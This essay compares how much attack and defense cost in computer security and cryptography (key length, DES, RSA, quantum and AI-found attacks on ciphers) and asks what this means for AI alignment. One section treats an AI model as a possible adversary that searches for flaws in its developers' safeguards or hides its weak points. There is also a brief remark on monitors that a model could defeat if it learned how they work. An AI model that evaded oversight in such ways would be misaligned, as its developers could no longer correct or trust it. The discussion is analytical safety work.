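# Where defense is cheaper than attack, and whether AI alignment can share the advantage

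## What it means for defense to be cheaper than attack

The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack something with the resources needed to protect it. The idea comes from the study of war. Writers on computer security have borrowed it, and most of them think that breaking into computers is easier than keeping intruders out. Encryption is the standard exception, because a phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, while a government that tried every key would never finish. Such exceptions interest researchers in AI alignment, which is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. These researchers expect to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they would benefit if the weaker party had the advantage.

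### Why attackers usually have the easier job

In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier states the usual presumption that defenders have to protect against every vulnerability, while an attacker has to find only one. Ross Anderson illustrated the problem with numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* in 2001. Suppose a large program contains a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 1 percent. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which does not follow from his stated rates; the corrected figures are worse for the defender.) Different testers find different bugs, so a defender can do far more testing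 than an attacker and still miss the bug the attacker finds.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) contains a formula for the same intuition:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers b)

Here b is the chance that an attacker gets past one layer of defense. If b is 10 percent and a path into the system has three layers, an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of getting through that path. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. Adding layers to each path lowers this chance, while adding paths raises it. The numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the paths are independent, but one stolen password can open many real ones.

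Both calculations assume that flaws are plentiful and that a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, but neither is always true. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders win whenever breaking in costs more than the prize is worth, even if flaws exist. Running a program in a compartment with few privileges forces the attacker to chain several flaws together. Monitoring reverses the slogan, because an intruder who makes one visible mistake may lose everything. TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) calls this the intruder's dilemma, because a single trace is enough for the defender to start a response. The defender must still know where to look, and Gaynor warns that people who overrate their own detection give the advantage back to the attacker.

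Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws. Anderson pointed out that a single fix, such as a new compiler, might remove half the dangerous bugs at once, and that designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. He doubted that vendors would accept such a small core, because it would make applications harder to write. Ciphers give the defender a clearer advantage. In his *Afterword* to Schneier's cryptography textbook, Blaze (1996) observed that a good cryptosystem makes the attacker's job much harder than the legitimate user's, and that almost nothing else in computer security has this property. For cyber conflict as a whole, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that the offense is favored and nine that the defense is.

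### Three ways to measure the balance

Some of that disagreement comes from people measuring different things. The oldest measure is a ratio of costs at a given moment. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to seize territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, studied Stuxnet, the sabotage software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and concluded that in addition to costs, analysts have to count what the operation is worth to each side and how capable each organization is.

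A cost ratio can also change as budgets grow. Suppose each centimeter of steel in a door costs a shopkeeper $100 and costs a burglar $300 to drill through. Suppose too that each ten-digit wheel on a combination lock costs the shopkeeper $10, and each combination costs the burglar one cent to try.

| Defense | Shopkeeper pays | Burglar pays | Burglar's cost per shopkeeper's dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
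| Door, 1 cm | $100 | $300 | $3 |
| Door, 10 cm | $1,000 | $3,000 | $3 |
| Lock, 3 wheels | $30 | $10 | $0.33 |
| Lock, 6 wheels | $60 | $10,000 | $167 |
| Lock, 9 wheels | $90 | $10,000,000 | $111,111 |

Judged by cost ratio alone, the door is a good purchase and the three-wheel lock is a bad one. But a burglar with three times the shopkeeper's budget can get through a door of any thickness, while adding six wheels to the lock makes it too expensive for any burglar to open. Strictly, a defender has the advantage when holding off an attack costs less than mounting it and the gap does not close as both sides spend more, a definition the door only just meets. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, by Garfinkel and Dafoe, formally analyzes how the balance changes with investment.

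The lock works so well because the burglar must search through a million combinations, while the lock only has to check the one on its dials. Anderson's testers, by contrast, were all searching, so the side with more resources gained only in proportion to the hours it put in. It therefore matters which side has to search and which only has to check, regardless of how much either spends today. The table also leaves out ways around the lock. If the shop has a window, a burglar can break it with a brick, and adding wheels to the lock doesn't make that any harder. An acquaintance of Blaze's at the US National Security Agency joked that real systems were so insecure that the agency never needed to crack the standard cipher of the day.

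Whether defense beats attack in an experiment also depends on what counts as a successful defense. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) staged 23 hacking matches between teams of AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. Both teams in a match received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to patch their own and break into the other. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 percent) patched at least one flaw and 13 (28.3 percent) broke in. If attack and defense were equally likely to succeed, a gap that large would appear in about 2 of every 100 such experiments. When the researchers tightened the definition of a successful defense, only 11 teams (23.9 percent) had patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 7 (15.2 percent) had also kept every intruder out.

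Under the stricter rules, the defenders lost their lead and the attackers came out slightly ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. With so few teams, the strictest comparison is consistent with anything from a small lead for the defenders to a lead of nearly thirty points for the attackers. Requiring defenders to patch only one flaw was already generous to them, since an attacker can use any flaw that remains. The defending agents also started with administrator passwords, while the attacking agents had only a network address. The experiment is better evidence about how the rules affect the result than about whether AI favors attack.

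### Searching, checking and proving

Computer scientists describe the work a task takes by how it grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n. With n³ steps, doubling the input multiplies the work by eight. In exponential time, the steps grow like 2ⁿ, so adding one to n doubles the work. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Some growth rates fall between the two, so a problem can lie beyond polynomial time without needing exponential time.

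The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether some selection from a list of sixty whole numbers adds up to a given target. Anyone given a correct selection can confirm it with at most 59 additions. Finding one by brute force can mean trying up to 2⁶⁰ selections, about a billion billion. A faster method splits the list in two and matches sums from one half against sums from the other, which requires only about a billion sums for each half. Whether every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time is still an open question, known as P versus NP. A defense that depends on the attacker's search being hard therefore usually depends on nobody having found a fast enough method.

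Finding a flaw in a program works the same way. Anyone who finds an input that crashes the program can share it, and others can run it to confirm the crash. The defender wants to establish that no such input exists. Testing cannot cover every possible input, but a proof can. Someone first has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Engineers then look for a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification, written so that another program can check every step. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it takes little effort, and no attacker can find a counterexample to a true theorem.

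The checking program must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim, because the guarantee is lost if it does. Rejecting a valid proof only wastes the engineers' time. Every proof also has a trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct: the hardware, the compiler that translates the code into machine instructions, the proof checker, any unproved code, and the specification itself. Attackers of a proved system have to look for flaws there. Suppose a password program is proved to answer only "yes" or "no", and never "yes" to a wrong password. If it compares letters one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can time the answers precisely can then recover the password letter by letter. The theorem is still true, because the specification didn't cover how long the program takes to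 answer.

### Treating one's own AI system as the adversary

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this way of thinking to alignment in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, of which 10¹⁰⁰ make it misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not turn up one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and searches for them deliberately might find one. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes more from the search than from malice, because any strong, nonrandom pressure toward particular outcomes can drive a system into states its designers never imagined. He therefore thinks the lesson carries over to AI, where a powerful system searching for ways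 to reach a goal exerts such pressure whether or not an attacker is involved.

He then distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which is imagining attacks and blocking them, from a deeper habit of removing assumptions. An ordinary paranoid who worries about a stolen password file encrypts it and hides the key, then perhaps hides six more keys. But a thief who can read two hidden keys off the disk can probably read all seven. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The system can still check a password, but a thief with the file has to guess the passwords, which is quick only if they are easy to guess.

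For AI, the same habit leads to design rules. A system should measure its own improvement, rather than rely on developers' guesses about how fast it might improve, and suspend itself past a set amount until a programmer has reviewed it. It should use only the capabilities an operator has approved, so that safety does not depend on someone saying "no" in time. It should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can add robustness afterwards, because every part exposed to such pressure, and every part those parts touch, has to be robust from the start.

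His advice not to depend on outwitting the attacker is the link to cheap defense. The MIRI dialogue points out that if a system has no way to misbehave, it does not matter that the attacker is smarter than the designer. Developers would want this protection when a model outthinks its reviewers. But password hashing works because cryptographers found functions that are hard to reverse, and the dialogue offers no equivalent for an AI system's goals.

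Applying any of this to alignment also requires deciding who the attacker is. When a user writes prompts to make a chatbot break its rules, the user attacks and the developer defends, much as in ordinary security. When the worry is the model itself, the model is the attacker, and the defenders are the developer who built it and whoever reviews its work. The developer can copy the model, rerun it on the same input, inspect its internal numbers and retrain it, none of which a defender can do to a human attacker. But the developer also wants to use the model's work, and has no specification of good behavior precise enough to prove that the model meets it.

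Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that training a model to have good values is unlike security because usually no intelligence is looking for flaws in the method. Attackers adapt to a security product that blocks 99 percent of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none. A training technique that yields good values 99 percent of the time keeps working, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training, does not adapt to defeat it. Pope grants that users attack deployed models, but notes that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. He also thinks a model can have good values without perfect resistance. Enough pain or hunger could make any person act badly, and he judges a person or model by whether they steer away from such situations.

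*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* replies to this kind of skepticism. It argues that if the developers' safety assumptions are false, a learner smarter than they are can discover this, and training pushes it to act on the truth. The developers would then be better off with a weaker learner, which is a sign of an adversarial situation even if nobody intends harm. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares an AI built slightly wrong to a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them. Anyone would call a capable model with hostile aims an adversary, so the dispute is mostly about how likely training is to produce one.

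Pope's 99 percent figure is persuasive if it describes training runs, where failures happen by chance and nothing makes the next run worse. It is much less reassuring if it describes situations, because a user, or a model with its own aims, can search for the remaining 1 percent.

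## Secret keys: each added bit doubles the attacker's search

Encryption with a shared key works like the shopkeeper's combination lock, with bits (zeros and ones) in place of wheels. The sender and receiver share a secret key of n bits. The sender uses it to scramble the message with a procedure called a cipher, and the receiver uses it to unscramble the message. An eavesdropper who has the scrambled text can try every key in turn, which is called exhaustive search. Wrong keys produce gibberish, so the right one is usually easy to recognize. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Shannon illustrated this with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. Two of the 26 shifts still gave plausible English after four letters of his sample text, but only the correct one did after five.

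### The arithmetic of guessing

An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values. If the defender picks one at random, an attacker who tries them one by one will find it on average halfway through, after about 2ⁿ⁻¹ guesses. For a 128-bit key that is 2¹²⁷ guesses, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A machine making 10¹⁸ guesses a second would need 1.7 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 5 trillion years, and adding one bit to the key would double that time.

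| Key length | Average number of guesses | Time at 10¹⁸ guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.04 seconds |
| 64 bits | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9 seconds |
| 80 bits | 6.0 × 10²³ | 7 days |
| 128 bits | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 5.4 trillion years |
| 129 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10.8 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁵¹ years |

That guessing rate is high but not absurd. Jaques (2024) puts the Bitcoin network at about 2⁶⁹ hashes a second, roughly 600 times that rate. If all that hardware could test keys as fast as it computes hashes, finding a 128-bit key would still take about 9 billion years on average.

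The defender's work grows at most roughly in proportion to the key length. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used shared-key cipher, scrambles data in repeated rounds, 10 with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. Moving from the shorter key to the longer one adds 40 percent more rounds and multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸. Key length is therefore a security parameter, a number the defender can raise, with little extra work, to make attack harder.

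An attacker never has to do more work than exhaustive search, and a weakness in the cipher can make the work far smaller. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet puzzle solvers break it by hand because some letters appear more often than others. Nobody has published a practical shortcut for AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-found attack on a version of AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7, but the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) judged it no threat to the full cipher.

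A faster general search method could also invalidate the table. In October 2026 OpenAI published one for 3-SAT, a logic problem that can represent the search for a key. The algorithm's running time eventually grows more slowly than exponentially. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

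### Why only the key has to be secret

These calculations assume that the attacker knows exactly how the cipher works. The assumption goes back to August Kerckhoffs, who in 1883 published six principles for securing military telegraph messages. The best known is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the more general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A key is easier to replace than a cipher because two people can switch to a new key in moments, while a new cipher requires changing every device that uses the old one.

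Shannon defended the same assumption because it is pessimistic and therefore safe, and because the enemy will eventually find out the system. He also showed that keeping the method secret adds little security. If an eavesdropper thinks the sender might be using any of three ciphers, the choice of cipher is in effect part of the key. This triples the search at most, and the defender could do better by adding two bits to the key, which quadruples it. By this standard, a developer should not rely on a monitoring system that would fail if the monitored AI model learned its design.

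### A cipher that no amount of computing can break

Suppose a general will send only "yes" or "no", and the general and the recipient have secretly flipped a coin in advance. If it came up heads, 0 means yes and 1 means no; if it came up tails, the meanings are reversed. An eavesdropper who thought "yes" was 70 percent likely should still think so after seeing a 0, because either answer had an even chance of producing a 0. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. In symbols, P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every scrambled text E, so intercepting the text gives the enemy no information about the message, however fast their computers are.

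Longer messages need a fresh coin flip for every bit. This is the one-time pad, which Shannon knew as the Vernam system, and he proved that nothing cheaper would do:

- Under any one key, different messages must give different scrambled texts, or the receiver could not tell them apart. There are therefore at least as many scrambled texts as messages.
- Every message must be able to produce every one of those texts. Otherwise, seeing a particular text would rule some messages out.
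- Turning one message into different texts takes different keys, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

Sending a gigabyte of video this way requires a gigabyte of random key, which the sender must first get to the receiver in secret. Reusing the key leaks information. If the general uses one coin flip for two answers, an eavesdropper learns whether the answers were the same. Shannon thought perfect secrecy was practical for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where there were few possible messages.

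Everyone else uses a short key for a lot of text, and so gives up the proof. Shannon divided the size of the key by the redundancy of the language to estimate how much text an eavesdropper needs before only one sensible reading remains. With his figure for English, the estimate for a 128-bit key is about 55 letters. An attacker with unlimited computing power could therefore read almost any longer message, so ordinary encryption is secure only because searching for the key takes too much computation.

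### A key that was too short

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 with 56-bit keys, which allow about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. In the 1990s officials were still saying that breaking one message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, disproved this with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and took less than a year to build. It tested 88 billion keys a second and took 56 hours to find the key to a contest message, which read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys."

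EFF was somewhat lucky, because at that rate 56 hours is enough to test only about a quarter of the keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days. Six months later, the same machine working with nearly 100,000 personal computers broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. Against a 128-bit key, the original machine would have needed about 6 × 10¹⁹ years on average.

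Cryptographers had known for years that DES keys were too short. But the government had pressed industry to use DES or something weaker, and hundreds of products contained it. Longer keys would have needed little extra computing, so the obstacles were political and commercial. A security parameter such as key length protects people only if someone raises it before attackers can break the current setting.

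### What quantum search does to the exponent

Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, finds the one right answer among N candidates in about π/4 × √N steps. For a 128-bit key, √N is 2⁶⁴, so the algorithm appears to halve the key's effective length. Even if it does, the defender could restore the old margin by doubling the key length, which AES already allows.

The loss is smaller in practice, because Grover's steps have to run one after another. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda compares this with ordinary search, where 65,536 processors can split the keys evenly and finish 65,536 times sooner. That would cut a 3,000-year search for a 64-bit key to about 16 days. If 65,536 quantum computers split a 128-bit search, each finishes only 256 times sooner, because its time is proportional to the square root of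 the number of keys it searches. The total work rises from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁷². Valsorda calculates that breaking AES-128 within ten years, at one microsecond per operation, would take 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel.

*Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2* (Karagiannis, 2026) provides machine-checked proofs of this kind of accounting. The proofs assume Zalka's 1997 result that no other way of dividing the search would do better. If each machine can perform up to 2⁶⁴ operations in a row, the attack needs about 140 million machines. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses that limit to represent about a decade of computing. The limit is about 65,000 times the number of operations Valsorda allows for a decade, so the attack needs far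 fewer machines.

Karagiannis's theorems also imply that once a time limit forces the attacker to use many machines, the minimum total work grows with the square of the number of Grover steps, and so in proportion to N, the number of keys. Each added bit then doubles the attacker's work, as in an ordinary search. NIST expects AES-128 to remain secure for decades, provided nobody finds a new weakness in the cipher.

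### What the advantage depends on

The defender's advantage depends on three conditions. The key must be uniformly random and unknown to the attacker, the defender must be free to lengthen it, and the task must be as narrow as hiding a message from anyone without the key. DES kept its key at 56 bits, and faster computers eventually made it practical to try every key.

Passwords are usually not random enough to make secure keys. Kerckhoffs wanted keys that people could remember without writing them down, but memorable keys are easier to guess. Suppose someone chooses one of 100,000 common words, adds two digits, and has a program turn the result into a 128-bit key. An attacker who guesses this method has only 10 million passwords to try, which would take under three hours at a thousand a second. The key has only about 23 bits of uncertainty, and making it 256 bits long would add none. Shannon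 stated the general rule that a cipher cannot create more uncertainty about the message than there is about the key.

Developers who test an AI model on unpublished questions have a similar problem. The questions have to resemble what people might really ask, so they cannot be as unpredictable as a random key.

Attackers can also avoid the cipher. Encryption protects a message while it travels, but the sender's and receiver's devices hold both the key and the readable text. Someone who breaks into either device can read what its owner reads, no matter how long the key is.

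In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, published in June 2026, Schneier writes that adding one bit to a key gives the defender slightly more work but doubles the attacker's, an imbalance cryptographers have exploited for many years. He calls computer security "much more balanced", an arms race in which a new attack or defense can shift the advantage overnight. He had made a similar argument in a 2000 book and a 2010 essay, where he said that cryptography was badly suited to stopping viruses, identity theft and network break-ins. As he puts it, "math has no agency; it can't actually secure anything". Programmers have to turn it into software, which runs under an operating system, on hardware, on a network, and in the hands of users, and each of these brings weaknesses that a longer key doesn't fix.

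In the same piece, Schneier wrote that AI was changing cybersecurity but "isn't advancing cryptography". Anthropic announced its seven-round AES attack eight weeks later. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) inferred from government guidance that the weaknesses were in elliptic-curve systems, a form of public-key cryptography that does not rely on a key shared in advance.

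## Public-key encryption: an advantage that rests on unproved mathematics

Two strangers cannot use a cipher such as AES until they share a key, and if one of them sends the key over the network, an eavesdropper can copy it. Public-key encryption solves this by giving each person a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the owner's public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which the owner never sends. Because the two keys are mathematically related, an attacker could in principle compute the private one from the public one. The defender's advantage depends on that computation taking too long to be practical, and nobody has proved that it must take that long for any public-key system in use.

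### RSA with small numbers

RSA, the best-known public-key system, is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who invented it in 1977. Suppose the owner of a key picks two primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. The public key consists of 55 and an exponent, here 3.

1. To encrypt the number 8, the sender computes 8³ = 512, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 17.
2. To find the private exponent, the owner subtracts 1 from each prime, which gives 4 and 10. The smallest number that both of these divide is 20. Three times the private exponent must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, and 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21.
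3. To decrypt, the owner computes 17⁷ = 410,338,673 and divides by 55. The remainder is 8, the original number.

An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 17. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 × 11 can repeat the second step and read the message. Factoring 55 is easy, but a typical modern key is a 2,048-bit number with 617 digits. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way to recover them from the product with existing computers.

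The best published method for factoring such a number N, the number field sieve, takes roughly this many steps:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion and the owner's by about eight. Key length is therefore a security parameter for RSA too, though a weaker one than for AES. Doubling the attacker's work takes about 41 more bits for a 2,048-bit RSA key, compared with one more bit for an AES key.

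A better factoring method might exist, and nobody has proved that an attacker needs to factor N at all. Hurst (2026) writes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many public-key systems, cryptographers can at least prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently. Nobody knows how hard that problem is.

### Why typical cases have to be hard

If P equaled NP and someone found a practical algorithm, public-key encryption would be breakable, because a guessed private key is easy to check. But a proof that P differs from NP would not make encryption safe. It would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and those inputs might be so rare that they never come up in practice. For example, finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial, because half of all whole numbers are even. RSA keys are hard to factor because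 their owners make them by multiplying two large primes.

Encryption needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying large primes is a candidate. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on which kinds of hard problems exist. He imagined a schoolteacher trying to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss with a problem that Gauss could not solve but whose answer the teacher could show the class.

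| World | What is true there | Can the teacher stump Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | No. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher could check. |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist, but they are hard to find | Only by spending about as long finding the problem as Gauss spends solving it. |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, but the teacher doesn't know the answer either. |
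| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes, and the teacher knows the answer. |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes. The teacher and a favorite pupil can even agree on the problem aloud, and Gauss still can't solve it. |

Of Impagliazzo's five possible worlds of computational complexity, Minicrypt allows shared-key encryption, but public-key encryption requires Cryptomania. A proof that P differs from NP would leave the last four worlds open. Anyone who hoped to restrain an AI system with a problem it could not solve would also need the cases it actually met to be hard, and someone would have to be able to produce those cases along with their answers.

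### What a quantum computer would do to RSA

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way to factor numbers on a quantum computer. His algorithm looks for a repeating pattern in remainders. Dividing the powers of 21 by 55, for example, leaves remainders of 21, 1, 21, 1 and so on, which repeat every two steps. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 21, and its neighbors, 20 and 22, share the factors 5 and 11, respectively, with 55. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it efficiently.

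Longer keys are enough to counter Grover's search, but they give almost no protection against Shor's algorithm. Its running time is polynomial, growing roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling the length of an RSA key would therefore require about eight times as much computation from both the attacker and the owner, so longer keys would no longer increase the owner's advantage. Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve systems, which do much the same job as RSA with shorter keys.

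No existing machine comes close to running it on real keys. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website, lists 21 as the largest number factored this way on quantum hardware. It also cites a 2025 estimate that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit key. To prepare for such machines, NIST began choosing replacements based on other mathematical problems. Its post-quantum standards include ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a digital signature system that lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key.

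### Failed candidates and factoring records

Some candidates to replace RSA turned out to be insecure. Researchers broke one, SIKE, in 2022, and Anthropic notes that the attack took an hour on a laptop.

HAWK, a candidate signature system, lasted longer. By July 2026 it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognize that two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same grid seen from different angles. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but had not established whether an attacker could find one. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattices and mostly helped with project management. One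 AI agent had rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second agent made it work.

The attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break because the attack still takes exponential time. HAWK's designers could have restored the original margin by doubling the key size, but short keys were much of the system's appeal. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

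Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, reasonably treats both failures as evidence that NIST's process works, since nobody yet depended on either system. But the main reason to trust the systems people do depend on is that they too have survived years of review. In HAWK, a model found in days what human reviewers had missed for two years, so surviving two years of human review is now weaker evidence that a system is secure.

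RSA itself weakened somewhat in 2026 for a different reason, when people factored two large numbers of the kind its keys use. Both came from a list that the company founded by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1991 for people to try to factor, according to Scientific American. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a key of that size is about as hard to break as a 74-bit secret key. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude's help and posted both primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

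Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). By the formula for the number field sieve, a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor, so the same setup would need about a trillion GPU-years. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys, which some old systems still use. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A key's owner can respond to faster factoring software by using a longer key, but a break like SIKE's forces everyone to change systems.

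### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was an assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but the hypothesis held that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest inputs. For every such c, OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

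Theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer hold. The consequences for deployed encryption are much smaller, because encryption depends on typical inputs being hard, while the hypothesis concerned the hardest ones. RSA's security never depended on it, since the number field sieve already factors numbers in less than exponential time. By Szeider's calculation, the new method starts to help only on inputs far too large for any computer to store. Researchers have since used the refutation to attack structured lattices, the kind behind ML-KEM, on ordinary computers. But the running time of these attacks is only "slightly subexponential", according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that assesses reported breaks.

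The refutation does not settle P versus NP. Still, most theorists had believed the hypothesis, largely because many people had failed to find a faster algorithm. Trust in RSA and lattice-based encryption rests on the same kind of evidence.

### A faster quantum attack on structured lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on a lattice problem called learning with errors. Someone chooses secret numbers x and y and publishes equations such as 3x + 4y ≈ 26, each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, anyone could find x and y with school algebra. With small errors, hundreds of unknowns, and arithmetic that keeps only remainders, nobody knows a fast way to recover the secret numbers.

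A system with 256 unknowns and 256 equations has 65,536 coefficients. To save space and time, designers can choose only the first 256 and generate the others by shifting them along, row by row, and flipping some signs. A lattice built this way is structured. If all the coefficients are chosen independently, it is unstructured, or generic. ML-KEM combines several structured blocks into one table of coefficients. Each block's size is its degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k.

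The savings cost nothing in security as long as attackers cannot use the pattern. The most practical attacks essentially ignore it, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. But on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits it. For the common family of structured lattices that the standards use, its running time is about

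n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this becomes n^(O(log n)), where O(log n) means at most a constant times log n. Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial, because it is faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The table compares simple examples of each.

| n | Polynomial: n³ | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) | Exponential: 2ⁿ |
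|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁴ | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 2³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |

The running-time formula hides constants in the exponent, so the attack may need far more than the 2⁶⁴ steps one might infer from the table for a block of 256. If the hidden factor were 16, for example, 2⁶⁴ would become 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG, which used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, concluded that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach.

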